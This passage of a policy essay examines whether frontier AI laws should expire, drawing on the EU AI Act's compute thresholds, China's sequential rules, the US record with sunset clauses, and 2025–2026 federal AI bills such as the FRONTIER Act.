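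Caputo thought the EU's law was vulnerable even though its drafters had tried to make it adaptable. It regulates "models", while the danger might come from agents and other systems that companies build from them. Although the threshold of 10^25 operations creates only a presumption, he expected it to decide most cases in practice, since the AI Office could hardly evaluate every general-purpose model in Europe. He allowed that a breakthrough might restore the old pattern, and that existing rules would then keep working.

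The first big test seemed to support him. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI had focused on post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions. But the reasons appear to have been temporary. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that a run of 10^27 operations would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, at a time when post-training offered similar gains for much less money.

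In November 2026 OpenAI published a chart of its models' pretraining loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that actually come next in a text. The loss falls from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model, and the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka took this as confirmation that pretraining had never plateaued (Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, see a "remarkable acceleration" over the past year or so. Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published in reply, also falls.

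Pretraining has kept improving, so the ceiling that Caputo feared hasn't appeared. His conclusion about thresholds has held up better than his reason for it. Both charts plot loss against time, and Raschka says he would still like to see OpenAI's plotted against training compute. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models used no more than 10^26 operations, the legal threshold, a good part of the improvement must have come from better data and methods.

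California's drafters, writing several months after Caputo, avoided one of the problems he raised. He doubted whether the EU's phrase "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" would cover the new reasoning models, but SB 53 explicitly names reinforcement learning. A narrow definition written a year later could include a technique that had become important in the meantime. Supporters of expiry hope for roughly the same result each time a law comes up for renewal, though here it happened because a different legislature was writing a new law.

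### Broad wording in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission started with broad wording. Its April 2021 proposal aimed for a definition of AI that was "as technology neutral and future proof as possible", and it based duties on how people would use a system. Programs that sorted job applicants or graded exams would face strict requirements, while spam filters would face almost none, whatever methods they used.

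The Commission's definition of an AI system was easily broad enough to include ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. But the rest of the scheme assumed that each system has an intended purpose. A single language model can sort job applicants, grade exams and filter spam, and its developer may not know which of these a customer intends. The original proposal had no duties for the developers of such models.

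France, Germany and Italy objected that a special tier of rules for the largest models would abandon the principle that the EU's AI Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". Technology companies made the same complaint. The EU's legislators added the rules anyway, and the final Act of 2024 has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, including the presumption at 10^25 operations.

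*Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, a 2025 article in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, concludes that these departures from neutrality "significantly improved" the Act's scope and durability. Without them, the Act would have been badly out of date on the day it took effect. The article also credits the broad definition of AI with keeping later systems inside the law and praises the Commission's powers to amend parts of the Act, so it doesn't recommend narrow wording everywhere. Its main point is that neutral wording and durable wording are different, though EU officials and lobbyists tend to treat them as the same.

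This evidence is limited because the article is a close reading of nine documents, including the Act itself, and was written before most of the duties on general-purpose models could be enforced. Its method also counts a provision as good for durability if it brings more systems within the law, so the 10^25 threshold is a success by that standard. A company whose unremarkable model crosses the threshold in 2028 would consider the rule out of date, but the method cannot account for that objection.

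Still, the case counts against the expectation that general language goes out of date slowly. The Commission's proposal needed major repairs after 19 months, before it had become law. The American threshold lasted longer before there was good evidence that it missed leading models. These are only two cases, and luck played a part in both, since the Commission finished its draft at an especially bad time. But broad wording can hide an assumption about technology just as a number can. The assumption is also harder to notice in broad wording, because nobody publishes yearly estimates of how well a phrase like "intended purpose" still fits the technology.

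The EU's capability test may be the most durable part of its scheme, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones and so can't fall behind the frontier. But it may also stop covering models that are still dangerous. Suppose a model released in 2026 can give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. By 2030 much stronger models will exist, and a newly released copy of the 2026 model might no longer count as having "high-impact capabilities", though it would be exactly as dangerous as before. The Commission could then cover it only by using its other powers.

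### China's rules, one technology at a time

China has come closest to writing a sequence of narrow rules for AI. Caputo describes how its government first regulated the algorithms that recommend videos and news online, then "deep synthesis", which mostly means deepfakes, and in 2023 issued measures on generative AI in response to ChatGPT. The first two sets of rules dealt mainly with what a system does for its users. The 2023 measures also covered how developers train their models and what data they use.

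Each round of regulation helped with the next. In 2021 the Chinese government began requiring companies to file details of their recommendation algorithms in a registry, which it later extended to other kinds of algorithms, including frontier models. Caputo thought this might leave China better prepared than the United States or Europe for a world with many capable developers, because its officials were already used to tracking large numbers of algorithms. This is encouraging for supporters of narrow rules, since officials could regulate chatbots in 2023 without having foreseen them in 2021, and they gained experience on easier problems first.

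The Chinese example is a weaker precedent for rules that expire. The earlier rules stayed in force when the later ones arrived, so no expiry date forced the government to write new ones. In addition, administrative agencies, led by the country's internet regulator, issued the rules without needing a vote in an elected legislature. That is closer to Congress letting an agency update rules than to Congress having to pass a new law every few years.

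According to Caputo, China's officials were moving toward more general regulation as AI itself became more general. In 2023 the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences circulated a draft of a comprehensive AI law, with special reporting duties for frontier models and a "negative list" of models that would need government permission before release. The government had still not published an official version when Caputo was writing two years later. In the meantime, the rules companies had to follow were the narrow ones. Caputo's paper describes what those rules cover but has no data on whether they prevented any harm.

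## What legislatures do when a law is due to expire

An outdated definition gives legislators a reason to reopen a law, and an end date sets a deadline for doing so. American legislatures have put end dates on laws since the 18th century, and their record shows how well a deadline separates rules worth keeping from rules that have stopped working.

### When expiry beats permanence

A simple model with invented numbers shows which facts about legislatures matter most. Suppose a frontier AI rule comes up for review a few years after it passes, and let q be the chance that it still fits the technology. Keeping a rule that still fits brings benefit B, and keeping one that no longer fits does harm C. If the law has a sunset clause, legislators renew a rule that still fits with probability r and one that no longer fits with probability s. If the law is permanent, a rule that still fits stays in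 force, and legislators repeal one that no longer fits with probability a.

On average the permanent law is worth qB − (1 − q)(1 − a)C, and the expiring law is worth qrB − (1 − q)sC. Expiry is better when

(1 − q)(1 − a − s)C > q(1 − r)B

Expiry prevents harm by ending bad rules that legislators would not otherwise have repealed, but it also loses the benefits of good rules that lapse.

Let q = 0.5, a = 0.2, r = 0.9, s = 0.3 and C = 10. If B is also 10, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is 0.5, so expiry is clearly the better choice. If B is 100, as it might be for a rule that helps prevent a catastrophe, the right side rises to 5 and expiry is the worse choice. The two sides are equal when B = 50.

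| Case | Harm avoided | Benefit lost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers, B = 10 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Expiry |
| Starting numbers, B = 100 | 2.5 | 5 | Permanence |
| B = 10, but legislators renew 90% of rules whether or not they fit | −0.5 | 0.5 | Permanence |
| B = 10, but legislators repeal 70% of unfitting permanent rules | 0 | 0.5 | Permanence |

An end date does little good if renewal votes don't depend on how well a rule fits. In that case, when q is 0.5 and B is at least as large as C, expiring rules do worse at every renewal rate than rules with no end date. This is because expiry ends good rules as often as bad ones, and legislators would have repealed some of the bad ones anyway.

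The model leaves out what many supporters of expiry want most, which is a better rule in place of the old one. Let m be the chance that a sunset leads legislators to replace an unfitting rule with one that fits, and n the chance that they would do so under a permanent law. Including this benefit adds (1 − q)(m − n)B to the left side. If B is 100, expiry becomes the better choice when m exceeds n by more than 0.05. So even for a rule that guards against catastrophe, a slightly higher chance of replacing a bad rule with a good one would justify the risk of a lapse.

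### What changes when the default changes

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the law professor Jacob Gersen starts from the point that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if nobody acts. That difference matters because passing anything through Congress takes a lot of effort.

Legislators put effort into passing a law and then defending it, and an end date changes the timing of that effort. If a law will lapse after three years, its opponents have little reason to fight for repeal in the second year, since blocking renewal in the third is easier. Supporters therefore face little opposition at first and a hard fight near the end. A ten-year law gives them less relief early on, because opponents treat it as permanent until the end date is near. Gersen doesn't think either kind of law always takes more effort overall. But an 18-month AI law would give supporters almost no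 break before the renewal fight.

Gersen's main argument for temporary laws is that voting in stages lets legislators use what they have learned since the first vote. It also gives any panic that distorted their judgment time to fade. Expiry therefore helps when the first decision was probably wrong and hurts when it was probably right, a likelihood the model represents with q. Gersen would make temporary laws the normal response to newly recognized risks, which include catastrophic risk from AI.

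Alexander Hamilton made an early version of this argument in the *Federalist Papers*. The Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Hamilton expected each vote to make Congress reconsider whether to keep an army, and he expected the opposition to warn the public of any abuse. Gersen finds this plausible but not obviously right, because legislators might pass a temporary law more casually and examine it less closely when it comes up for renewal.

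Two of his modern examples had opposite outcomes. Congress put end dates on parts of the PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law it passed after the September 2001 attacks. After fierce debate and a three-month extension, it renewed most of them in March 2006. In 2004 it let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse, despite proposals to make it permanent. Legislators didn't renew everything automatically, but it is hard to tell from either outcome whether evidence about the law's effects changed anyone's mind.

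*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* gives a reason to think it often doesn't. In its model, renewal depends on whether certain key legislators find the underlying permanent policy acceptable, not on the temporary policy itself. Members' past votes also help predict how newer colleagues will vote. If this is right, a rule that no longer fits and a rule that still works would face much the same vote, so r and s may be close together, which is the case in which expiry does worst.

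### Lobbying for renewal

Rebecca Kysar argues in *Lasting Legislation* (2011) that sunset clauses mainly help lawmakers and lobbyists. Lawmakers can end a temporary law by doing nothing, but to repeal a permanent one they need both houses of Congress and the president. Companies therefore take the threat of expiry more seriously than the threat of repeal, and spend more to avert it.

Her evidence comes from temporary tax breaks, which Congress used to renew in batches every year or two. A lobbyist described telling clients that a permanent extension was a long shot, then winning them one more year, after which "your client thinks you're a hero and they sign on for another year". When a staff member asked a member of Congress why the tax breaks weren't permanent, the member replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" These are anecdotes, but the number of expiring tax provisions did grow. Congressional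 staff listed 18 that expired in 1990. A list published in 2010 had 251 due to expire by 2020, including 69 in 2010.

The best-known temporary tax break, a credit for research and development, had survived on renewals for nearly three decades when President Obama proposed making it permanent. Republican senators asked instead for another extension, with improvements. Congress made the credit permanent in 2015, and early the next year it also made permanent the Internet Tax Freedom Act's temporary ban on taxing internet access.

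A temporary law is worth less to a company than a permanent one, which should limit what the company will pay for each enactment. Gersen calculates that if a law brings a benefit v every year and the company values each year's benefit at δ times the previous year's, a permanent law is worth v/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.9, that is 10v, while a three-year law is worth 2.71v. Kysar replies that lawmakers can still collect more in total by selling the same benefit repeatedly, partly because campaign-finance law caps what they can take at one time.

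Tax breaks are an imperfect guide to how legislatures would treat expiring AI safety rules. Companies that benefit from a tax break lobby for its renewal, so legislators are likely to renew it whether or not it benefits the public. Companies that have to pay for audits and safety tests would gain if the law requiring them lapsed, and the general public, whom the law protects, rarely lobbies, so industry lobbying could end a good safety law.

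Kysar also disputes Gersen's claim that temporary laws correct for panic, because people can underreact to a new risk too. They dislike a certain loss today more than an uncertain loss later, and they tend to read new evidence as confirming what they already believe. Her example is fossil fuels, where cutting back has immediate costs and the damage from continued use comes later. AI safety rules also impose costs now to prevent harm later, so legislators voting on renewal in a calm year could easily undervalue them.

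She recommends a general presumption against sunset clauses, but a weaker one for emergency or experimental laws. A first frontier AI law could reasonably count as experimental, so her argument is stronger against routine sunset clauses than against trying one once. It would also apply against giving the law a new expiry date at each renewal, as supporters of regular re-legislation intend.

### The dispute over financial regulation

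In finance, as in AI, companies invent new products faster than lawmakers can study them, and scholars have long debated whether financial laws should expire. Yale law professor Roberta Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that Congress writes its big financial laws during crises, when voters want action and nobody yet knows what went wrong, and that it then uses whatever proposals are already available. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at several large companies, copied its rule on internal controls from a 1991 banking law. She says nobody analyzed whether the rule suited public companies of every size.

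Such laws are hard to correct, and Romano gives three examples. Congress took decades to repeal the Glass-Steagall Act's separation of commercial and investment banking, long after most experts agreed it was flawed. It took 11 years to make fairly small changes to a 1977 law on foreign bribery, and eight years to exempt the smallest companies from Sarbanes-Oxley's requirement that an auditor vouch for their internal controls. If she is right that these provisions were mistakes, the value of a was zero in each case over a three-year period. But Romano chose these cases because Congress was slow to act, so they don't show how often it fixes a bad law quickly.

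Romano would have crisis laws expire after five or six years. Each law would list the criteria for judging it, such as whether it had made banks sounder and whether it had made credit more expensive for small businesses. A review panel would recommend repeal, renewal or revision. If the committees in Congress did not act in time, the panel's recommendation would automatically go to a floor vote. That would stop a committee chair from letting a good law expire by ignoring it, though both houses would still have to pass the renewal. *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*, which Romano wrote with the ecologist Simon Levin, adds that constant innovation in financial markets can undermine a regulation after it passes.

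John Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, worries that good laws weaken over time. Investors are scattered and badly organized, so the financial industry usually gets its way. A crisis changes this for a while, because ambitious politicians can win support by siding with investors. Once the crisis passes, regulators apply the new law half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and eventually legislators cut it back. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, traces this cycle, which he calls the Regulatory Sine Curve, back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720.

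If Coffee is right, a good law set to expire five years after a crisis would come up for renewal when it had the least support. He thinks the problem is worst for systemic risk, the danger that the whole financial system fails, because even groups that normally speak for investors may side with the banks to protect lending and jobs. He calls preventing it "a political orphan". Catastrophic AI risk is somewhat similar. A few advocacy groups lobby on it full time, but a legislator who weakens a safety rule is unlikely to hear from many angry constituents until something goes wrong.

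Romano replies that labor unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers are always organized and influential, and that businesses often disagree among themselves. She adds that a sunset review would involve public hearings, which are harder for an industry to dominate than an agency's technical rulemaking. Her point about hearings has merit, but they didn't prevent the outcomes Kysar describes in tax law, and the groups she names have little at stake in a rule about dangerous AI models.

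Coffee also thinks mandatory expiry is unnecessary, because the flaws in reform laws "are usually quickly eliminated" once industry recovers its influence. Romano calls this inconsistent, because Coffee can't claim both that agencies are too close to business and that they will repair bad laws in the public interest. But an agency close to an industry could still repair bad laws, because it would want to relax any rule that cost the industry money, whether wasteful or useful. In that case a would be high, but the model's assumption that a fitting permanent rule stays in force would be wrong, and permanence would protect good rules less well than it seems to.

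*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) finds that close elections, a bank megamerger and a pandemic have also led to major financial laws, and that it is nearly impossible to predict which events will. If that holds for AI, legislators will sometimes rewrite a permanent law years before a sunset would have made them do so. Some sunset dates will also arrive when nobody in power is interested.

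### What state reviews have removed

American states ran the largest trial of sunset clauses. Romano reports that 35 legislatures passed laws in the late 1970s that made state agencies expire unless legislators renewed them. Many states later dropped the reviews because they took so much time and money, though more than 20 still had some form of review when she wrote. She judges the reviews successful on balance, since they ended some agencies and improved others, but notes that no major agency disappeared and that most of the evidence is qualitative. Gersen is more skeptical, citing the judge and scholar Guido Calabresi, who thought the states had abolished only trivial regulations that they would probably have repealed anyway.

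Texas has one of the longest-running programs. Since 1977, a Sunset Advisory Commission, made up mostly of legislators and supported by a permanent staff, has reviewed the state's agencies about every 12 years. The commission counts about 40 agencies abolished and about 50 merged into others. Most agencies survive, but the bill that renews an agency usually also changes how it works. This is the best evidence here that a deadline can raise m, the chance of a good rewrite. But Texas has professional staff whose only job is to prepare for these votes, and few legislatures have anything similar for AI.

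Texas's sunset program has also come close to ending agencies that almost everyone wanted to keep. In 2017 a fight over an unrelated bill on transgender people's use of bathrooms blocked a renewal measure, and Texas needed a special session to save the board that licenses its doctors. In 2019 legislators failed to renew the board that licenses plumbers, and the governor kept it going with an emergency order. Texas law gives an expiring agency a year to wind down, which leaves some time to correct a mistake. A frontier AI law could include a similar grace period.

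### Rules that lapsed with broad support

The federal rules on chemical plants had no such protection. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security required plants that held dangerous chemicals to assess their vulnerability to terrorists and follow an approved security plan. Congress first authorized the program for three years, then kept extending it. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 for another extension. Senator Rand Paul objected to passing the bill without debate, the Senate left for its summer recess, and the program expired on 28 July. About 3,200 high-risk plants no longer had to follow their plans, and the department lost its power to inspect them. Two years later Congress had still not restored the program.

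Paul thought the program might duplicate other regulations and wanted a closer look at it, which is the kind of scrutiny that supporters of sunset clauses hope for. But the program lapsed before any such review, even though nearly every member of the House had voted to keep it.

The case also shows how r compounds when a law needs repeated renewal. If legislators renew a good rule nine times out of ten, it has a 59 percent chance of surviving five renewals (0.9^5). A frontier AI law with a three-year term would face that many in 15 years.

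The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed because of an unrelated dispute over federal spending. The law protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with one another and with the government. Its ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, just as the dispute shut down much of the federal government. Congress revived the law in November in the bill that ended the shutdown, but only until 30 January 2026. Members were still looking for a lasting extension that summer. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that a draft AI bill released in June would extend the law through fiscal 2035.

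This law protected businesses and had their support, which makes its lapse more worrying for supporters of expiring safety rules. Congress could certainly let a duty on business expire too. Because the extension is attached to a contested AI bill, legislators also can't judge it only by how well the law has worked.

Many more federal end dates pass with little effect. Congress often authorizes funding for a program for a fixed period and then keeps paying for it after the period ends. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* counted 1,264 expired authorizations. Almost half had expired at least ten years earlier, and the oldest dated from 1980. Congress still provided $516 billion that year for activities under 491 of them. The office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counted 1,447 expired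 authorizations and reported $494 billion in funding for activities under 512 of them.

A program can legally continue after its authorization expires, because the authorization guides decisions about money, while a separate law usually creates the program and stays in force. The budget office couldn't link 773 of the 2024 authorizations to any current funding, so some may belong to programs that Congress has abandoned. It also warns against reading precise trends into its counts. Even so, Congress has often waived House and Senate rules that are supposed to discourage spending without a current authorization.

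Congress often misses a deadline when it can do so without consequences. It can keep a program running past its expiration date by continuing to fund it. Funding can't extend a company's legal duty to test its models, though, so if Congress let a frontier AI law expire, companies could stop testing.

### Rules renewed without repair

Congress has also renewed rules without fixing known problems. One example is the Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988, which bans guns that a walk-through metal detector can't pick up and was originally set to expire after ten years. In May 2013 a Texas group published plans for a mostly plastic gun that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. The design included a block of steel to satisfy the law, but the gun worked without it, so a user could leave it out.

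The Act was due to expire that December, which gave Congress a deadline for responding to the new technology. Some senators wanted to require metal in a part the gun couldn't fire without. Others objected, and on the last day Congress renewed the old wording for ten years. It has since extended the Act again.

The old law still did some good because it defined the banned guns by whether a detector could find them, so it already covered a printed gun with no metal. A ban on particular plastics or methods of manufacture might have missed such a gun. This is therefore only a partial example of renewing a rule that fit poorly, and it also supports technology-neutral wording. But Congress did not fix a weakness that senators had pointed out, even though the law was due to expire at almost the ideal moment.

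Under temporary provisions of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, some states and counties needed federal approval before they could change their election rules. A formula selected them based on whether they had used devices such as literacy tests and whether fewer than half of their voting-age residents had registered or voted. Congress updated the formula when it renewed the provisions in 1970 and 1975. In 2006, it held long hearings, collected thousands of pages of evidence of continuing discrimination, and renewed the provisions for another 25 years, with a Senate vote of 98–0. But it did not update the formula, which still used data from 1964, 1968 and 1972.

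In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula 5–4 because Congress had not justified it by current conditions. Without a formula, the approval requirement applied almost nowhere, and Congress did not pass a new one over the next decade. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that Congress had good evidence that the old formula still covered the right places.

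In this case, Congress studied the problem in detail but left the formula alone, perhaps because choosing new places to cover would have split a nearly unanimous coalition. A threshold of 10^26 operations could also be renewed unchanged. Legislators who agreed that the number was out of date might disagree about whether to raise or lower it, and keeping it would be the easiest way to avoid a lapse. The earlier updates show that renewals can work as intended, but Congress made both within ten years of passing the Act.

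### AI laws amended without an end date

The remaining unknown, a in the model, is how often legislators correct a law that has no end date. Agencies sometimes review and correct their own regulations, and Frazier cites savings from several such reviews, including about $5 billion over five years from simpler reporting rules for hospitals and $2.5 billion from aligning hazardous chemical labels with international standards. He argues that if agencies find so much to correct in rules that experts and the public helped to write, legislators have probably made mistakes in statutes too, which supports a low q. He also notes that legislatures review their own work far less often than agencies do.

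AI laws have changed faster than Romano's financial examples would suggest. Colorado, New York and the EU all amended theirs within about two years of passing them, though none of the laws had a sunset clause. The EU's changes began in November 2025 as part of the Commission's "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify digital laws.

If a were 0.5 in the model and the other starting values stayed the same, expiry would still be better at B = 10, but the break-even point would fall from B = 50 to B = 20. Expiry would then be better only for rules with fairly small benefits.

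Three cases are too few to establish a figure for a, and other pressures contributed to each. Colorado's legislators faced a starting date that businesses said they couldn't meet and, by 2026, a lawsuit. In New York, the governor and legislative leaders had agreed on the changes as part of the deal to sign the bill, so the rewrite completed an earlier negotiation. The EU's legislators adopted their changes on 8 July 2026, less than four weeks before many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to apply. Evidently, a start date for duties can prompt legislators to act much as an expiry date can.

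The pressure from a starting date comes mainly from companies about to face new costs, so it favors delay and lighter duties. Colorado narrowed its law, the EU gave companies more time, and New York widened its law in some ways and narrowed it in others. None of them revised a permanent AI law because experience had shown it to be too weak. That is the kind of amendment that matters to people who fear catastrophe, and evidence on it is still missing.

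Legislators could also write a permanent law that schedules a stricter duty, such as outside testing before release, to begin in three years unless they vote to change it. Companies that opposed the duty would have to get the legislature to reconsider it, and if nobody acted, the law would become stricter. Lobbying could defeat the new duty before it began, just as it weakened Colorado's law, but the existing duties would remain in force during the debate.

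## What the law falls back to when a rule expires

An end date can help people who want strict AI rules or people who want none, depending on what applies afterwards. To renew an expiring federal law, its supporters need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. People who prefer the fallback only have to block renewal at one of those steps. The federal AI proposals since 2025 put their end dates on different things, so the results of not renewing them would be very different.

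### Pausing state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, distinguishes this kind of moratorium from ordinary preemption, in which Congress replaces state laws with federal ones. A moratorium pauses the states' authority for a limited time, and Congress doesn't have to put anything in its place.

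If Congress had passed the moratorium and then done nothing, the states would have regained their power to regulate AI in 2035. That default favored people who wanted stricter rules, but they would have had to wait ten years for it. Until then, only general law, such as fraud and negligence law, would have applied. Someone who expects the greatest danger around 2030 would have gained very little from the end date.

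Two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz, tried to save the moratorium by cutting it to five years. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. A second attempt, through the annual defense bill, failed in December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* notes that both times, supporters asked for preemption without a meaningful federal standard and caused an uproar. A shorter term would not have met the objection that there was no such standard.

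Dean Ball, who with Ketan Ramakrishnan had proposed regulating AI companies based on their spending, wrote a draft statute in 2025 that did include a federal standard. His *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* would bar states for three years from imposing new obligations on AI developers in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. The ban would cover only rules on how developers train, evaluate and release models, so states could still regulate the businesses that use those models.

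In return, developers that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research over the previous 36 months would have to publish a safety framework, including the conditions under which they would stop training or releasing a model. If minors might use their products, developers with at least 25 million monthly users would have to publish a description of how their models are meant to behave. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce both duties.

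The three-year limit applies only to the ban on state rules, and the transparency duties have no end date. If Congress did nothing, companies would keep their federal duties after the ban expired, and states could add more. Companies that wanted to keep the ban would therefore have to ask Congress to renew it, which suits people who fear that a weak first law will become a ceiling. The ban would still work against those people while it lasted, because no state could demand fuller safety assessments, which fall under Ball's disclosure category.

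### When the duties and the preemption expire together

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft, puts an end date on both sides of the bargain. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026. Four of its main parts would end three years after enactment:

- the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which would license outside auditors
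- the duties to publish safety frameworks and model reports and to report serious incidents
- the audits of large developers, due twice a year
- the ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models

Whistleblower protections and heavier penalties for fraud committed with AI have no end date. The draft also contains programs on education, the workforce and cybersecurity, some of which have their own end dates.

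The audit and framework duties would last much less than three years in practice. Companies would have up to a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor, so they might complete only four audits before the law expired. The preemption clause would take effect on the day of enactment, so states would have to stop enforcing their laws up to a year before the federal framework duty began. The law is meant to replace state rules, but it could leave a gap in regulation when it begins as well as when it expires.

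Preemption makes a state law unenforceable but doesn't remove it from the statute book. If Congress enacted the draft on 1 January 2027 and let it expire on 1 January 2030, the California, New York and Illinois laws would then apply again. Illinois's audits, due to begin in 2028, would happen for the first time. Because the draft would also bar states from establishing new laws on model development in the meantime, the three laws would return with their old wording, including the threshold of 10^26 operations.

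It is also hard to list exactly which state laws would be suspended and later return. The draft spares any state law "of general applicability", and LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* finds very little agreement among experts about what that phrase means for AI. The exemption clearly doesn't protect a law that singles out AI, such as SB 53. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office listed other laws the draft would displace, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and part of another on watermarks.

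Both sides would lose something at the end of the term, but companies have a reason to renew the whole package only if the fallback would cost them more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the federal duties cost a developer $20 million a year and the three state laws would cost it $5 million. The developer would save $15 million a year if the federal law lapsed, so it would prefer renewal only if it expected other states to impose more than $15 million a year in extra costs. The draft makes new state laws a less credible threat, because states couldn't pass any before the renewal vote.

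Congress could also renew some parts of the package and let others expire, because each of the main sections has its own sunset clause and nothing in the draft ties the preemption to the duties. If it renewed the ban on state laws but let the audits and safety frameworks expire, the result would be close to the moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025. Or it could renew the audits but forget to renew the agency that licenses the auditors.

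Even the permanent whistleblower protection depends partly on the temporary duties, because it covers employees who report a suspected violation of federal law related to AI. While the frontier duties were in force, it would protect an employee who reported that a company had lied about a dangerous model in its published safety report. Once those duties expired, the employee would be protected only if they suspected the company of breaking some other federal law.

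The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually wants less regulation, liked much of the draft but criticized its end dates. Perhaps its greatest concern was that most of the governance structure would wind down after three years. It argued that renewal would leave a complex system subject to "volatile political winds".

Events in the same month help explain why Cato, a libertarian group, would want the rules to last. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that the government had used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Complying was so complex that the company suspended access for every customer. Cato saw this as an informal process with unclear standards, and wanted a predictable one. If the federal duties lapsed, companies would again face orders like that, along with the state laws.

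Safety and consumer groups objected mainly to the preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

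An end date does little to answer these objections. The critics object to what states couldn't do for three years, which is a long time in frontier AI. When the term ended, states would be free to act again, but the federal audits that Steinhauser's side might have wanted to keep would also end.

### A permanent law that can only cover less

On 23 July, seven weeks after the draft's release, Obernolte introduced a shorter bill in the House, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with five original cosponsors, including Trahan. It is numbered H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Neither the bill's text nor the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, published by Rep. Trahan's office, includes a sunset. The bill's safety duties and its preemption would both last until Congress repealed them.

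The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the ones below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents, usually within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor yearly; register with the government |
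| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending in the same period | Have a licensed outside body assess at least every six months whether its safeguards are adequate |

A company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to reach a higher tier. A new laboratory that had spent $3 billion but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework. This weakens the main advantage of a spending test, which is covering a company before its products succeed.

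A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. Every two years the official would have to review them and decide "whether an increase is warranted". The review would have to cover improvements in algorithmic efficiency, although these usually call for a lower compute threshold. If training a model with a dangerous ability came to take only 10^25 operations, the official could not bring such models within the law.

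The bill therefore delegates only updates that free companies from duties. Epoch AI projects that many more models will exceed the threshold, which is a reason to allow increases. But if the law misses dangerous models, safety advocates would have to go back to Congress, and no expiry date would make legislators reconsider.

States would have limited room to fill the gap. The bill bars them from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. That ban is much narrower than the one in the June draft, which covered all state laws aimed at model development. States could still, for example, regulate how businesses use AI and protect children from it, and California could keep its whistleblower rules.

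Within those three areas, however, the preemption can reach further than the federal duties. The bill would stop states from requiring the developer of any AI model to report safety incidents, while the federal duty to report covers only frontier models. A company whose model fell just below 10^26 operations might not have to report an incident to anyone. Because the preemption has no end date, the states would not automatically regain the power to require such reports.

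The meaning of "new substantive obligations" could also be disputed. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets, but California could argue that the obligations in its law, SB 53, are not new because they have been in force since January 2026. Ball's draft contains the same phrase, so California could make the same argument there.

### Emergency orders that expire

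The FRONTIER Act puts its short end dates on the government's strongest power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding based on the facts at the time. A company that violated an order could pay up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

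When an order expires, the restriction on the company's model ends. This protects developers from restrictions that remain after the reasons for them are gone, and the Secretary can renew an order without a vote in Congress. Expiry suits a restriction on one model better than a whole safety law, because the evidence is specific and an official has to review it every three months.

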